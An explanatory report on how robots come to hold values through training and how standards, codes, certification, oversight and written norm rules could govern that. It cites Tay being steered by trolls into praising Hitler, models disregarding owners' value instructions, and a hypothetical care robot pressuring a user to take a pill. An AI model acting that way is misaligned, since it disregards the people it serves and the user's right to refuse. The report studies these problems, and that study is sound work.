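# Institutions and Norms for Governing How Robots Are Given Values and Trained

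## What is there to govern when a robot acquires values?

For most of their history, robots have worked in factories built around them, making movements that engineers programmed step by step. Many newer robots instead get their behaviour from training, without anyone specifying each movement in advance. A *control model* is the program that turns what a robot senses and what people tell it into movements. It learns from recorded examples and from practice. Some of these robots keep learning after a customer buys them.

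Training gives a robot skills and also determines what it does when two aims conflict, such as whether a delivery robot waits for a slow pedestrian or squeezes past to arrive on time. A *value* is a priority that shows in such conflicts; the word does not imply that the robot has feelings or beliefs. A *norm* is a rule of conduct that a community expects its members to follow in a given setting, such as knocking before entering a patient's room. A trained robot ends up with values whether or not anyone set out to teach them, so the practical question is who makes the choices that produce them and what outsiders can do about those choices.

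Suppose a home-care robot brings its user a pill every evening. A doctor prescribed the pill, and the user's daughter bought the robot. One evening the user refuses the pill. The robot could put it away and record the refusal, ask why, come back in an hour, repeat the doctor's reasons, call the daughter, or stand there holding out the pill until the user gives in. A control model could learn any of these responses, and none is a malfunction in the ordinary sense. People also disagree about which is right. *Machine Ethics* (Winfield, Michael and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which five ethicists judged a program's decisions in several fields of application. Agreement ranged from 75% to 100%, and the most contested question was whether a health worker or robot should accept a patient's decision about treatment as final or try to change the patient's mind.

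The example is a little ahead of the market, since few humanoid robots work in homes so far. *人形机器人出货量激增却难进家门* (吴, 2026), a report in the newspaper *National Business Daily*, describes a home robot giving night-time medication reminders in a furniture company's showroom in China in September 2026. Makers shipped about 18,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, most of them for entertainment, education and research. Stanford's AI Index 2026 put their success rate at household tasks at 89.4% in simulation but only about 12% in real homes. But sales are growing fast, and Chinese makers shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026. In the United States, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) reports that the company 1X takes orders for its humanoid NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026), a Reuters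 story, covers a San Francisco company that has begun to bet on house cleaning by humanoids.

### How a robot gets its behaviour, and where values enter

Most current control models start as general models trained on text and images from the web. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, describes how engineers typically take a model that can already answer questions about a photograph and train it further on records of robots at work until it outputs movements, usually in short sequences. 1X (2026) describes a similar process for NEO, in which training starts with internet-scale video and then uses robot data.

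The general model's training data may therefore include whatever is on the web about pills, patients and nagging relatives, and the company that trained the model chose that data. It is unclear how much of this affects the way the robot acts. In one set of experiments that Kadam and Parsa review, web data mainly helped a robot deal with objects missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. But those experiments measured performance on household chores, not how the robot treated people.

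Robots also learn from *demonstrations*, which are recorded examples of a task, often made by a person steering the robot remotely. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day steering a robot to pour the same cup of coffee. The control model π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of remotely steered work, by Kadam and Parsa's count. Newer models also use simulation and video of people doing things with their own hands. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 used 20,000 hours of such video.

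Demonstrators teach a robot most about values when something goes wrong. Suppose a company hires some people to steer a care robot and others to play a patient who refuses a glass the robot offers. If the people steering are nurses who have learnt to accept a refusal, the recordings will show the robot setting the glass down. If they are temporary staff who get a bonus for each completed handover, the recordings will show it offering the glass a second and third time. The employer chooses, instructs and pays the demonstrators, and the eventual user is not involved.

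A robot trained by imitation performs about as well as its demonstrators. To improve it further, developers use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, used this method at the company Physical Intelligence to train a model to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure. The robot loses one point for every time step, plus a large fixed penalty only if the attempt fails. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The developers use that prediction to calculate an *advantage* for each stretch of behaviour, which is the points collected during it, plus the points expected afterwards, minus the points expected before it began.

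Nobody in that study attempted the pill task, but the same arithmetic can be applied to it. At some moment the second model expects 100 more steps, or −100 points. The robot spends 50 steps repeating the doctor's reasons, the user wavers, and the estimate falls to 30 steps. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100, or +20. If the robot had spent those 50 steps listening and the estimate had stayed at 100, the advantage would have been −50. Training marks behaviour as positive when its advantage clears a threshold that the developers set for each task, and in use the model gets a cue to act as it did in the positive cases. Patience therefore counts as delay under this reward, unless somebody defines success to include a properly handled refusal.

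One of the laundry experiments shows how much that definition affects a robot's behaviour. The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. Amin and colleagues tightened the rule to count only shirts with the collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot met the stricter rule 97% of the time, without new demonstrations or corrections. A collar's position doesn't affect anyone's dignity, but the choice between "pill swallowed" and "pill offered, refusal recorded" can, and these are success criteria of the same sort. Whoever writes such criteria controls them, and so, at the next level down, do the raters who apply them.

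Developers can also write rules in ordinary language. Some collect them into a *robot constitution*, a list that a robot's model has to follow or that a check applies to it. In several systems in Kadam and Parsa's survey, one model reads instructions and splits them into small steps, and a second, separately trained model moves the arms. A rule such as "if the user refuses, ask once for the reason, then put the pill away" reaches the first model. How close the robot stands while it asks and how long it holds out the glass depend on the second model, and so largely on the demonstrations. The robot's maker or the model's supplier writes the rules. An owner may add instructions, and then somebody has to decide whose instructions take priority.

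People in the household also train the robot. One system in the survey, Hi Robot, takes live corrections from its user in ordinary language. According to The Robot Report, NEO's owners can book a remote operator from 1X to guide the robot through a chore it does not know, and the robot learns from the session. Owners can also set zones it must never enter. Researchers give corrections great weight. Amin and colleagues mark every action in an expert's correction as positive, whatever its estimated advantage, because they assume that experts always correct well. The method in *BEE* (2026) is more selective. A model learns to predict how a person would correct the robot, and training keeps the robot close to the person's corrections where they are consistent and lets it deviate more where they vary.

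BEE deals with fine arm movements, and its logic may not carry over to conversation. If it did, it would create a problem in the pill case. The daughter, who owns the robot, may be the one correcting it. She says "ask her again" every evening, and such a method would treat her consistency as a sign of reliability, even though her mother is the one who has to swallow the pill.

A robot can adapt during use without any change to its model's parameters, the numbers set by training. In *VLRLA* (2026), a robot improves this way by drawing on the history of its own observations, actions and rewards. Two robots with identical software could therefore come to treat a refusal differently in two homes, with no update for anyone to inspect.

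Updates can change many robots at once. *Continual learning* is learning that continues after a robot is sold, either in the single robot or through updates trained on data from many. Both EU and Chinese rules address it. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. They trained one shared model on the robots' pooled experience and sent it back to them. With typically a few hours of real-world running, the model reached an average success rate of 95%. The reward was 1 for a finished task and 0 for everything else.

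*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a similar loop with up to 96 robots. Operators mark each attempt as a success or a failure. After a failure, the system takes roughly the last three seconds of the attempt, searches all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments, and trains the shared model more heavily on what the robots did there. On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. If an untaken pill counted as a failure, the system would search for moments when other users were about to refuse but then took the pill, and train the model more heavily on whatever worked on them, such as a third offer or a mention of the doctor. Because the robots share a model, an update would spread pressure that succeeded in one home to others.

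The company that runs the training decides what counts as success and when to release the new version. 1X promises on its *NEO Home Robot* page that the robot "grows in abilities with every software update". Often, though, more than one company is involved. Popa (2026) reports in *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* that Robot.com sells a wheeled humanoid that runs on AI from Physical Intelligence. In such cases, the firm that answers to the customer may not be the one that chose the demonstrators and the rewards, and a regulator who questions the seller may find nobody there who can explain those choices.

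### Rules for makers, rules for robots, and four instruments

Winfield and colleagues divide robot ethics into two branches. The larger covers how the people who develop, make and operate robots should behave, and the smaller covers how the robot should behave. A rule for makers might be to record who labelled the training attempts, while a rule for the robot's conduct might be to ask once for the reason after a refusal and then stop. A robot cannot pay a fine or lose a licence, so a conduct rule has force only if some person or company is accountable for the robot following it. Following one sort of rule also doesn't guarantee that the other is followed. A firm can keep immaculate records and still produce a robot that nags, or produce a robot that behaves well in every test without anyone at the firm being able to say why.

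Safety engineering alone will not decide whether the robot in the pill example should press on or stop. A missed dose may harm the user, so a rule that only minimised physical harm would favour pressing on, while the case for stopping rests on the user's right to decide. A sceptic might still object that all this is just product safety, and Winfield and colleagues report a version of that objection, that the ethical robots built so far are merely "safety plus" machines. But Sárosi's (2025) review of 121 studies on humanoid robots, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, found that most work concerns physical safety, with less on standards and on social and ethical questions.

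Four instruments could govern the choices that training involves, and they apply at different points. A *standard* is a specification that a recognised body has agreed and published. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, and it can contain both sorts of rules. For the care robot, a standard could require the maker to write down what the robot does after a refusal, test this with actors, and document how raters label a refused pill, but it could do little to control what the daughter says in the kitchen.

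A *professional code* is a set of duties that a profession sets for its members. It governs only people, such as the engineer who writes the reward or the manager who instructs the raters, and it applies when they make their choices, before there is a robot to test. It could require the engineer to ask whether a pill taken after ten minutes of badgering should count as a success. Its reach is limited because demonstrators and raters do much of the teaching, and they may not belong to a profession with a code.

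*Certification* is an outside body's written statement that a product, process or person meets a standard. It therefore requires an existing standard, and for a product it covers only the version examined. A certifier could put the care robot through 200 staged refusals and count how often it stopped when it should. The result would not apply to a shared model that arrives by update three months later, or to habits that one robot has developed from its history in one home.

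*Oversight* is continuing supervision by someone with the power to ask for information and demand changes. This is usually a regulator, though a hospital's ethics board or a large investor can do some of it. Oversight can continue once the robot is in use, when the other instruments have less effect. Winfield and colleagues thought robots that reason explicitly about ethics were neither inevitable nor imminent. For such robots, they propose that a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of civil society scrutinise the rules or training cases, and that reviewers then check every ethical decision during a probationary period. Such a review depends on what the robot has stored. If an entry reads only "20:14, pill not taken", reviewers can't tell whether the robot withdrew politely or gave up after pressing the user repeatedly. They would need the user's words, the robot's actions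 and the version of the model running at the time.

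## Whose values should a robot learn, and who may teach it?

With a full record of the evening, reviewers could work out how long the robot pressed its user to take her pill, but they would need a standard to judge whether that was too long. The user, her daughter, the doctor, the manufacturer and the legislature all have some claim to set it. Writers on this question disagree partly about ethics and partly about whom to trust.

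### Learning from a community

The psychologist Bertram Malle argued that the community should help teach a robot its values in a 2015 essay about the film *Chappie*, in which criminals bring up an impressionable robot. He warned that robots that learn from whoever is around may become bullies as easily as saints. One remedy is *reactionary* learning, in which programmers write rules that stop a robot from learning anything socially undesirable. Malle favoured a more moderate approach, *democratic* learning, in which programmers set a few fundamental norms and the robot learns the rest from the people it lives among.

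The fixed norms must include preventing harm, especially to people, and being polite and respectful. These norms are too abstract to act on, so the community teaches the robot what politeness means in a given place and when one norm overrides another. For example, saving a life can take priority over politeness.

Malle also proposed a procedure for when teachers contradict each other. In his example, one teacher wants the robot to share things and another wants it to steal them. The robot has to notice the conflict and ask the wider community which teacher is legitimate. Malle expected the majority's answer to be a good guide, because at least a majority of a community's members typically hold its norms. The robot then learns from the teacher the majority endorses. If it later misbehaves, people use the record of its decisions to find what went wrong and correct it.

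The essay describes this proposal in only a few sentences, so anyone who built it would have to settle many details, such as who counts as a member and what the robot should do if 40% answer one way, 35% answer the other, and the rest don't respond. Members also vote on who may teach the robot rather than on what that teacher may teach, so the winner might gain authority over matters on which nobody voted. Stealing is an easy case because a norm against harm arguably rules it out already. The community's verdict matters more when the fixed norms conflict, as preventing harm and showing respect do when a patient refuses a pill.

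In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) report on interviews and focus groups at a nursing home about a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk them there. Every group agreed that the robot should ultimately accept a resident's refusal, but every group except the residents stressed that it should first try to motivate the person. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice, and one relative wanted the robot to show some authority, politely. Only five of the 23 participants were residents, the only people the robot would urge. The researchers took no vote, but if the participants had voted along group lines, urging would have won 18 to 5 even with every resident opposed.

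That is a good reason to keep some decisions away from the majority. The participants agreed more easily on who decides than on how hard the robot should push, which suggests that a community can sometimes settle the first question even when it cannot settle the second. But one caregiver thought some residents could not judge danger and should not be free to walk back to their rooms alone.

People outside the community have an even weaker position. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle compared the robot to a newborn, which learns "obviously, the norms of its community". He expected each robot to work in a narrow role, so one in a senior home would never need to know how to behave in a kindergarten. But a community's norms also cover how to treat outsiders. For example, the residents of an apartment block could teach the robot at their door to wave their guests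 through and keep couriers waiting in the rain. The couriers would meet the robot every day but have no say in what it learns.

A majority can be unjust to its own members too. The philosopher Regina Rini points out in *Raising good robots* (2017) that much of our cultural heritage seems to value men above women without plausible justification. In a village where people expect daughters to do the nursing, a care robot might learn to wake the daughter at night and let the son sleep, and most villagers, including some of the daughters, might approve.

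Some teachers may be hostile. In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn how young people talk by talking to them. Rini recounts how internet trolls got Tay to praise photos of Hitler and post ethnic slurs within hours. Microsoft shut it down and apologised. Tay is evidence against letting a robot learn from anyone who talks to it. It did not test Malle's scheme, because nobody put the trolls' lessons to a wider community, but a robot that crowdsources its norms would still need some way to stop trolls from dominating the vote.

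Malle thought that hatred and conflict between groups was perhaps the greatest threat. People are mostly kind to their own group but can be ruthless to others, and robots could learn this from them. He wrote that society will "somehow" have to protect robots from this. The fixed norms would stop the robot at the door from hitting a courier, but they don't settle whether leaving him in the rain is disrespectful, because the robot learns what respect means from the same community that holds the bias. Programmers could close this gap by defining respect in enough detail, but that would bring them most of the way back to reactionary learning, and Malle doesn't explain in his essay who should instruct them.

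### Ethicists and parents

Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, think robots should learn from ethicists. In an interview published in the Great Bend Tribune, Susan Anderson said that ordinary humans have "a pretty bad record" and that ethicists, who have more experience, are better judges. The couple's test case was much like the pill example, and the robot's options included notifying a doctor.

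*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that derives a principle from cases on which ethicists agree. One example is a car that can take over from its driver. In the first case, the driver leaves her lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist says to leave her alone. Taking over would gain nothing on safety or lane-keeping, and leaving her alone scores 2 points higher on respect for her autonomy. In the second case, the driver weaves for no visible reason. The ethicist favours taking over, which gains 2 points for lane-keeping and loses 2 for autonomy. From these judgements, the program infers that an action is preferable if it improves lane-keeping by at least 1 point, or if it worsens neither lane-keeping nor autonomy by more than 1. Further cases refine the rule. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program flags the contradiction, and the ethicist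 has to find the difference between the cases or change a verdict.

The 75% to 100% agreement that Winfield and colleagues report comes from a test of this program. Five ethicists each answered 28 questions, and 123 of their 140 answers matched the program's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, whose answers all matched. Without that person, overall agreement falls from 88% to 85%. More seriously, 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned its principles from. The test is some evidence that a handful of ethicists can agree with one another, but weaker evidence that the principles apply to new cases.

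The Andersons say that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. That works for a machine that can stay out of the matter, but a robot standing at a bedside with a glass of water can't, because waiting, leaving and phoning the daughter are all among the options in dispute. The Andersons also claim, more hopefully, that people will agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. The nursing-home interviews fit that claim, at least on the point that the robot may motivate the resident but the resident decides.

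*RobotEQ* (2026), a test of robots' social behaviour, used a language model to draft a document of norms for each robot role, such as teaching assistant, covering matters like physical contact and privacy. Experts in the field then revised and extended the draft, and a robot's model can look up the result while it works. Their knowledge of service work may be more useful at a bedside than moral philosophy. But they started from a language model's draft, and it is easier to correct what a draft includes than to notice what it leaves out.

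Rini compares raising children with teaching future robots that can reflect on their morals and explain them. She argues that training such robots simply to copy us would be self-serving, and that they might come to resent it. If we left them to work out morality alone, we couldn't tell whether they had surpassed us or gone badly wrong. She would treat them like teenagers, who start with many of our norms and gradually form their own. When a robot makes a choice that looks strange, it must give an intelligible reason, one we can see might move someone even if it does not move us. People may then argue with the robot but should not reprogram it, and they should intervene only to prevent obvious, immediate harm.

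This rule suits today's products poorly. "The doctor prescribed it, and you were ill last week" is an intelligible reason for offering a pill a fourth time, and a fourth offer does no obvious, immediate harm, so the daughter would have to out-argue the robot. In the systems described earlier, where one model handles language and another moves the arms, a fluent explanation may also have little to do with why the arm stayed out. Parents bring up one child at a time and live with the results, while a manufacturer can send the same training to thousands of homes overnight. Shared models are a problem for Malle's newborn too, because a model that runs robots in both Lyon and Osaka has no single community to learn from.

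### Owners, makers and governments

Buyers will probably expect the final say over how a robot behaves in their homes, since they paid for it, know the household and have to live with its mistakes. But how much say they get depends on the maker. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten models used in robotics on 8,707 household scenes in which several sensible actions served different values. In one scene, a woman is crouching in tears in a hallway where water has spilled, and the robot can either mop the floor or comfort her. When left to choose, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy.

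The researchers then told the models which value to put first. When that value matched a model's own choice, the model picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When the two conflicted, it did so only 13% to 25% of the time, while picking at random would have scored about 20%. Failure to understand the options explains only part of this, because even models that correctly identified the value behind an action followed the conflicting instruction in under 30% of cases. Further training on such scenes raised one small model's score on the conflicting cases from 18% to 78%. The models chose from written options for computer-generated pictures, and none controlled a robot. Still, a robot like this may not act on an owner's instruction to put privacy first unless the manufacturer has trained it to follow such instructions.

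The owner may also be the wrong person to obey, as the daughter may be in the pill example. Buying a robot gives the owner authority over the machine, but it is hard to see how it could give her authority over another adult's treatment.

Manufacturers have the most power over training and can claim to know the system best. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes how one AI company uses that position. The company publishes a document, the Model Spec, that states how its models should behave, and revises it as it learns from use and public feedback. OpenAI says that publishing it gives more people something concrete to question, but the company still decides what to change.

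*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a company's internal process is the wrong place to make rules with public effects, because the public does not recognise that process as having authority over it. The paper proposes instead that a public body adopt the rules openly, publish them with its reasons, and renew or amend them through public procedures. The body need not be a parliament, and the paper also mentions city authorities, professional orders with public duties, and industry codes under a regulator's supervision. This would give the courier at the door somewhere to complain, provided he belongs to the public that the body represents. A state's norms can still be unjust, however, and a state has more power to enforce them than an apartment block does.

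These claims conflict less if each covers a different kind of choice. The person mainly affected by an action could decide about refusals, the owner could decide about routines such as when to vacuum, and public rules could set limits that neither may override. The nursing-home interviews offer some support for letting the affected person decide about refusals. They also show that someone has to judge whether a confused resident can still decide for herself, and the robot probably should not make that judgment.

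### Asking the public

The best-known attempt to find out what the public wants from machines is the Moral Machine, an online survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should spare. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

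The strength of these preferences varied by country. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries than in a group centred on Latin America. People in more individualistic countries more strongly preferred to save the greater number. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

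The survey has serious limits as a guide to what robots should learn. The visitors chose to take part, and they were disproportionately young, male and university-educated. They were told exactly who would die, but no one can predict that with certainty before a real crash. They also had to choose between two deaths, so we can learn little from the results about everyday conduct, such as how close to drive to a cyclist. A popular preference can also be an unfair basis for a rule. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already rejected any distinction by age or other personal features in unavoidable accidents.

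The later projects described here, which all concern language models rather than robots, asked people for rules or for judgements on particular answers. The AI company Anthropic collected principles from about 1,000 American adults through an online platform. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the researchers reduced these to 75, about half of which overlapped with the company's own list. The public's principles put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. In the project's own paper, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the team reports training one model on the public list and another on the company's. The first did as well as the second on performance tests and showed less bias.

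Some of the raw suggestions would have made poor rules, such as the proposal that the AI should "promote the strong leader", which is listed in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Others contradicted each other. One person wanted the AI to be intensely honest at all times, and another wanted it always to take people's feelings into account. Both are reasonable, but a care robot can't always do both when its user asks whether she is getting worse. Somebody had to select and edit the suggestions, which gave them a good deal of influence over the result.

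OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a similar exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each ranked four possible answers to questions the company had picked. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, and an internal review adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that the participants never saw the final proposals and that it still has to work out how to handle disagreement among participants.

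*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), a Danish proposal, addresses such disagreement. Citizens would propose and challenge the rules for a national AI model, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide. Where people still disagreed after informed discussion, the committee would mark the rule as contested and record a minority version beside the main one. The disagreement must be about values, not facts, and an identifiable group must hold the minority view. The nursing home case might qualify. The main version could let the robot encourage a reluctant resident once, and a minority version, if residents wanted one, could have it accept the first refusal. The robot could use the main version by default and switch to the other for any resident who asked.

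Beltoft and colleagues tested the process against hostile participants, but only in simulation. They simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of whose members were developers they assumed to be honest. In at least 95% of runs, at least 90% of the adopted rules were harmless as long as no more than 55% of citizens were trying to slip harmful rules through. When more citizens were hostile, the process was reliable only if developers had three quarters of the committee seats.

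Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Honest members misjudge a proposal 15% of the time, and hostile ones back a harmful rule 95% of the time. If every citizen is hostile, a harmful rule can expect about 24 votes from the 25 citizens and 4 from the 25 developers, for a total of 28 when 25 are enough. With 38 developers and 12 citizens, it gets about 17 and fails. The safety therefore depends on trusting the developers, and Beltoft and colleagues concede that extra developer seats take real power from citizens. The simulation also labels every rule as harmful or harmless in advance, but in difficult cases people dispute that label. Even without hostile citizens, the committee fell behind, and only 77% of the harmless proposals got through. Real standards committees, whose members need time and money to attend, have a similar problem.

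### When the robot changes its teachers

All these ways of consulting people assume that people's norms exist independently of the robot. Jackson and Williams found reason to doubt this in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019). They showed 58 people a video of a humanoid robot in a laboratory and asked how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers. Most thought it clearly wrong. Half then watched a person tell the robot to knock over "the computer" and the robot ask whether to knock over the left or the right one. The other half saw the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "knock over".

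Everyone then answered the question again. Those who had seen the first exchange now rated knocking over a computer as more permissible, by about one standard deviation relative to the others, a large effect. They also thought the robot considered it more permissible. The robot never touched a computer and had only asked for clarification, but its question implied that it was willing to knock one over. Many dialogue systems ask such questions automatically, before checking whether the request is acceptable.

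Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's request, rather than the robot's reply, may have caused the shift. They measured questionnaire answers, not behaviour, and did not test whether the effect lasted. Earlier experiments with written dialogues gave similar results but did not settle the cause either.

If the effect is real, it is a particular problem for Malle's procedure, which relies on the robot asking questions. If a robot asks its neighbours whether to learn from the person teaching it to share or the one teaching it to steal, it presents stealing as an option. A care robot might ask the daughter, "Shall I try her again now or after the news?" After a few weeks, she may find repeated offers normal, and her answers may then reflect an attitude the robot helped to create when it consults her about its manners. With a shared model, the same drift could happen in many homes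 at once and look like a growing consensus. Jackson and Williams suggest that robots might instead reinforce a norm by refusing tactfully or by asking "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?", but they had not yet tested these replies.

Consulting people before a robot arrives avoids that influence, but they then have to make decisions about a robot they have never worked with. Mott and Williams, in *Community Futures With Morally Capable Robotic Technology*, imagine a school where teachers, administrators and parents have to choose a classroom robot based on news and advertising. A company may claim that its robot can always tell when people are being rude, or can read children's feelings from their faces, although both are difficult and unreliable. The school also has to decide in advance which conflicts the robot may handle alone and when a teacher must step in. Parents may have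 to decide whether their child can be with the robot unsupervised. The children have the least say in these decisions, although they will spend the most time with the robot.

Mott and Williams want to prepare such communities through better education about technology. They adapt existing guidelines for schools, which include asking who benefits from a technology and who suffers, and remembering that even fully automatic systems need human control at some point. They offer no evidence yet that this leads to better choices. A school could also write down what its teachers, parents and pupils consider acceptable before the robot is delivered, and ask them again after a year. If the answers had changed, the school would have to find out whether people had learned more about the robot or merely got used to it.

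## How are values turned into rules that outsiders can check?

Before an inspector can use a school's list of what its teachers, parents and pupils consider acceptable, somebody has to establish which norms they really share, then word those norms so that two inspectors would read them the same way, and then link the wording to things the robot can sense and do. Researchers have developed several ways of doing this, which differ mostly in how much they leave to interpretation, and so in how easily an outsider could catch a violation.

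### Finding out which norms people hold

*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues at Brown University, 2020) defines a norm as an instruction that enough members of a community follow and demand of each other. Queuing in a coffee shop is a norm, but putting milk in coffee is a preference, because many people do it and nobody demands it. By this test, the therapist's remark that nursing-home staff always try at least twice describes a practice, but does not establish whether people there would demand it of a new carer.

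In the first experiment, 80 people recruited online looked at pictures of places such as a library or a restaurant. They had a minute per picture to type what people are supposed to do there or, if they were in the second group, what people are not allowed to do. The researchers took the ten most common answers from each group for each of eight places. Of the 80 things people should do, 70 came up for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. Training a robot to behave properly in a library therefore does little to prepare it for what people expect of it in a restaurant.

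When people had to think of norms themselves, they agreed on only a few. In a second experiment, 100 people saw a picture with a series of actions and answered yes or no to each. Nearly everyone recognised the things one should do in the place shown. Prohibitions were harder for people in both experiments. They came up with fewer, took longer to recognise them, and were worse at telling a place's own prohibitions from those of other places. This is a problem for regulators, who would probably want to begin with what the robot must never do. Showing people a list of candidate norms helps, but requires someone to prepare the list first.

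The participants judged what people should do, and they might expect something different from a robot. For a nursing robot, Malle and colleagues would also consult training materials and hospital manuals and interview those involved. Each norm would get a strength between −1 (forbidden) and +1 (required), and people would then correct the robot's proposed plans, first in text and later in virtual reality. The researchers had not yet tested the whole scheme.

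### From a principle to a rule with exceptions

In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) describe how to turn a principle such as autonomy into a rule a machine can follow. They call the results SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. Their example is a robot that helps someone dress. Stakeholders first choose the principles that matter in that setting. A robot can't detect autonomy, so they pick a stand-in it can detect, such as spoken consent, and match it to a capability, such as voice recognition. Then they draft a simple rule and look for principles it threatens.

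One such rule is that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. This respects her autonomy but may expose her to the street, so the group adds an exception that if she is undressed, the robot leaves them closed and explains why. Being refused might upset her badly, so under a second exception the robot opens them if she is highly distressed. The group notes which values each exception helps and which it harms. The second helps autonomy and psychological health but harms privacy. One could easily disagree with that choice, since a distressed person may be the one who most needs the curtains closed. But a critic can point to the exact clause they object to, which is hard to do with a trained model.

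Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, set out the fixed grammar for these rules. A rule names an event, sometimes a condition, then a response and usually a deadline. Exceptions start with "unless", and if several hold at once, the last one applies. A rule for the pill example could look like this:

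```
when PillRefused then PutPillAway within 2 minutes
unless userIsConfused then CallDaughter within 10 minutes
unless doseIsCritical then CallNurse within 5 minutes
```

The order of the exceptions matters. If a confused user refuses a critical dose, the robot calls the nurse. If the exceptions were swapped, it would call the daughter instead and could take twice as long to do so. Applying some of the rule's terms also requires hard judgements. A pharmacist could mark a dose as critical in advance, but a person or a trained model has to decide whether the user is confused.

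Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) work through almost the same case in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*. Under their rules, if the user refuses a critical medicine, such as insulin, the robot must administer it and call support. If she refuses a vitamin tablet, the robot counts the refusal and calls support at the tenth. The case is hypothetical, and the researchers had not yet consulted carers or patients. The first rule would override the kind of refusal that people in the nursing-home interviews wanted respected, although they were discussing a walk to therapy, not insulin.

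A small mistake in the paper also shows why written rules are useful. The English version of the rule gives the robot two hours if a critical medicine is of moderate or low urgency. The coded version gives two hours only for low urgency, so the robot would have one minute for a medicine of moderate urgency. Anyone who compares the two versions can find the error. If a control model had learned the same error from demonstrations, there would be no text to compare.

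### How software finds conflicts between rules

A care robot might have dozens of such rules, written by people with different concerns. Suppose a privacy rule forbids the robot to call the nurse for 60 minutes after the user asks to be left alone. The user asks at 20:00, then refuses a critical pill at 20:14. The pill rule requires a call by 20:19, but the privacy rule forbids one until 21:00. Each rule is reasonable alone, and the people who wrote them may not have foreseen the conflict.

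*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that searches for conflicts between rules by translating the whole set into logic. A solver takes a situation that triggers a rule and looks for any continuation that breaks no rule. If it finds none, the tool reports the conflict and the rules responsible. It distinguishes rules that can never be triggered without a violation from rules that clash only in certain situations. It also looks for redundant rules, for rules so strict that they block something the robot is supposed to do, and for harmful behaviour that the rules still allow. Calinescu and colleagues describe a second tool, which compares rules in pairs and keeps track of timing.

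Calinescu and colleagues apply both tools to a prototype home-care robot, whose uses they defined with an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. One rule makes the robot call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another makes it call within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, unless she does not agree, in which case it must not call for four minutes. Suppose the robot finds her on the floor at 8:00, she refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off at 8:01. The first rule then requires a call by 8:03, but the second forbids one before 8:04.

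Their repair cuts the ban from four minutes to one, which removes the conflict but also shortens the protection for everyone who falls and refuses help, even when there is no fire. An exception for fires would have been narrower, and their account of the running robot does give the smoke alarm priority.

The other tool revealed a worse problem. An unconscious person can't agree to anything, so the rule as written forbade the robot to call for help when she needed it most. The repair applies the ban only if she is responsive, so the robot must be able to tell whether she is, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and using a trained model to check for an answer.

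Software can also check a design against the rules. In one design, engineers had accidentally let the robot finish its current task before it dealt with an emergency. The software produced a sequence of events in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the call comes after five minutes instead of four.

*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) says that people without technical training struggle to understand the sequences the pairwise checker produces, and it offers a language model to explain them. A lawyer on the panel would then depend on the model's explanation, so an engineer should probably check it too. No tool can determine which of two conflicting rules should take priority, so that decision belongs to whoever has the authority to choose the robot's values.

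### Norms for roles instead of robots

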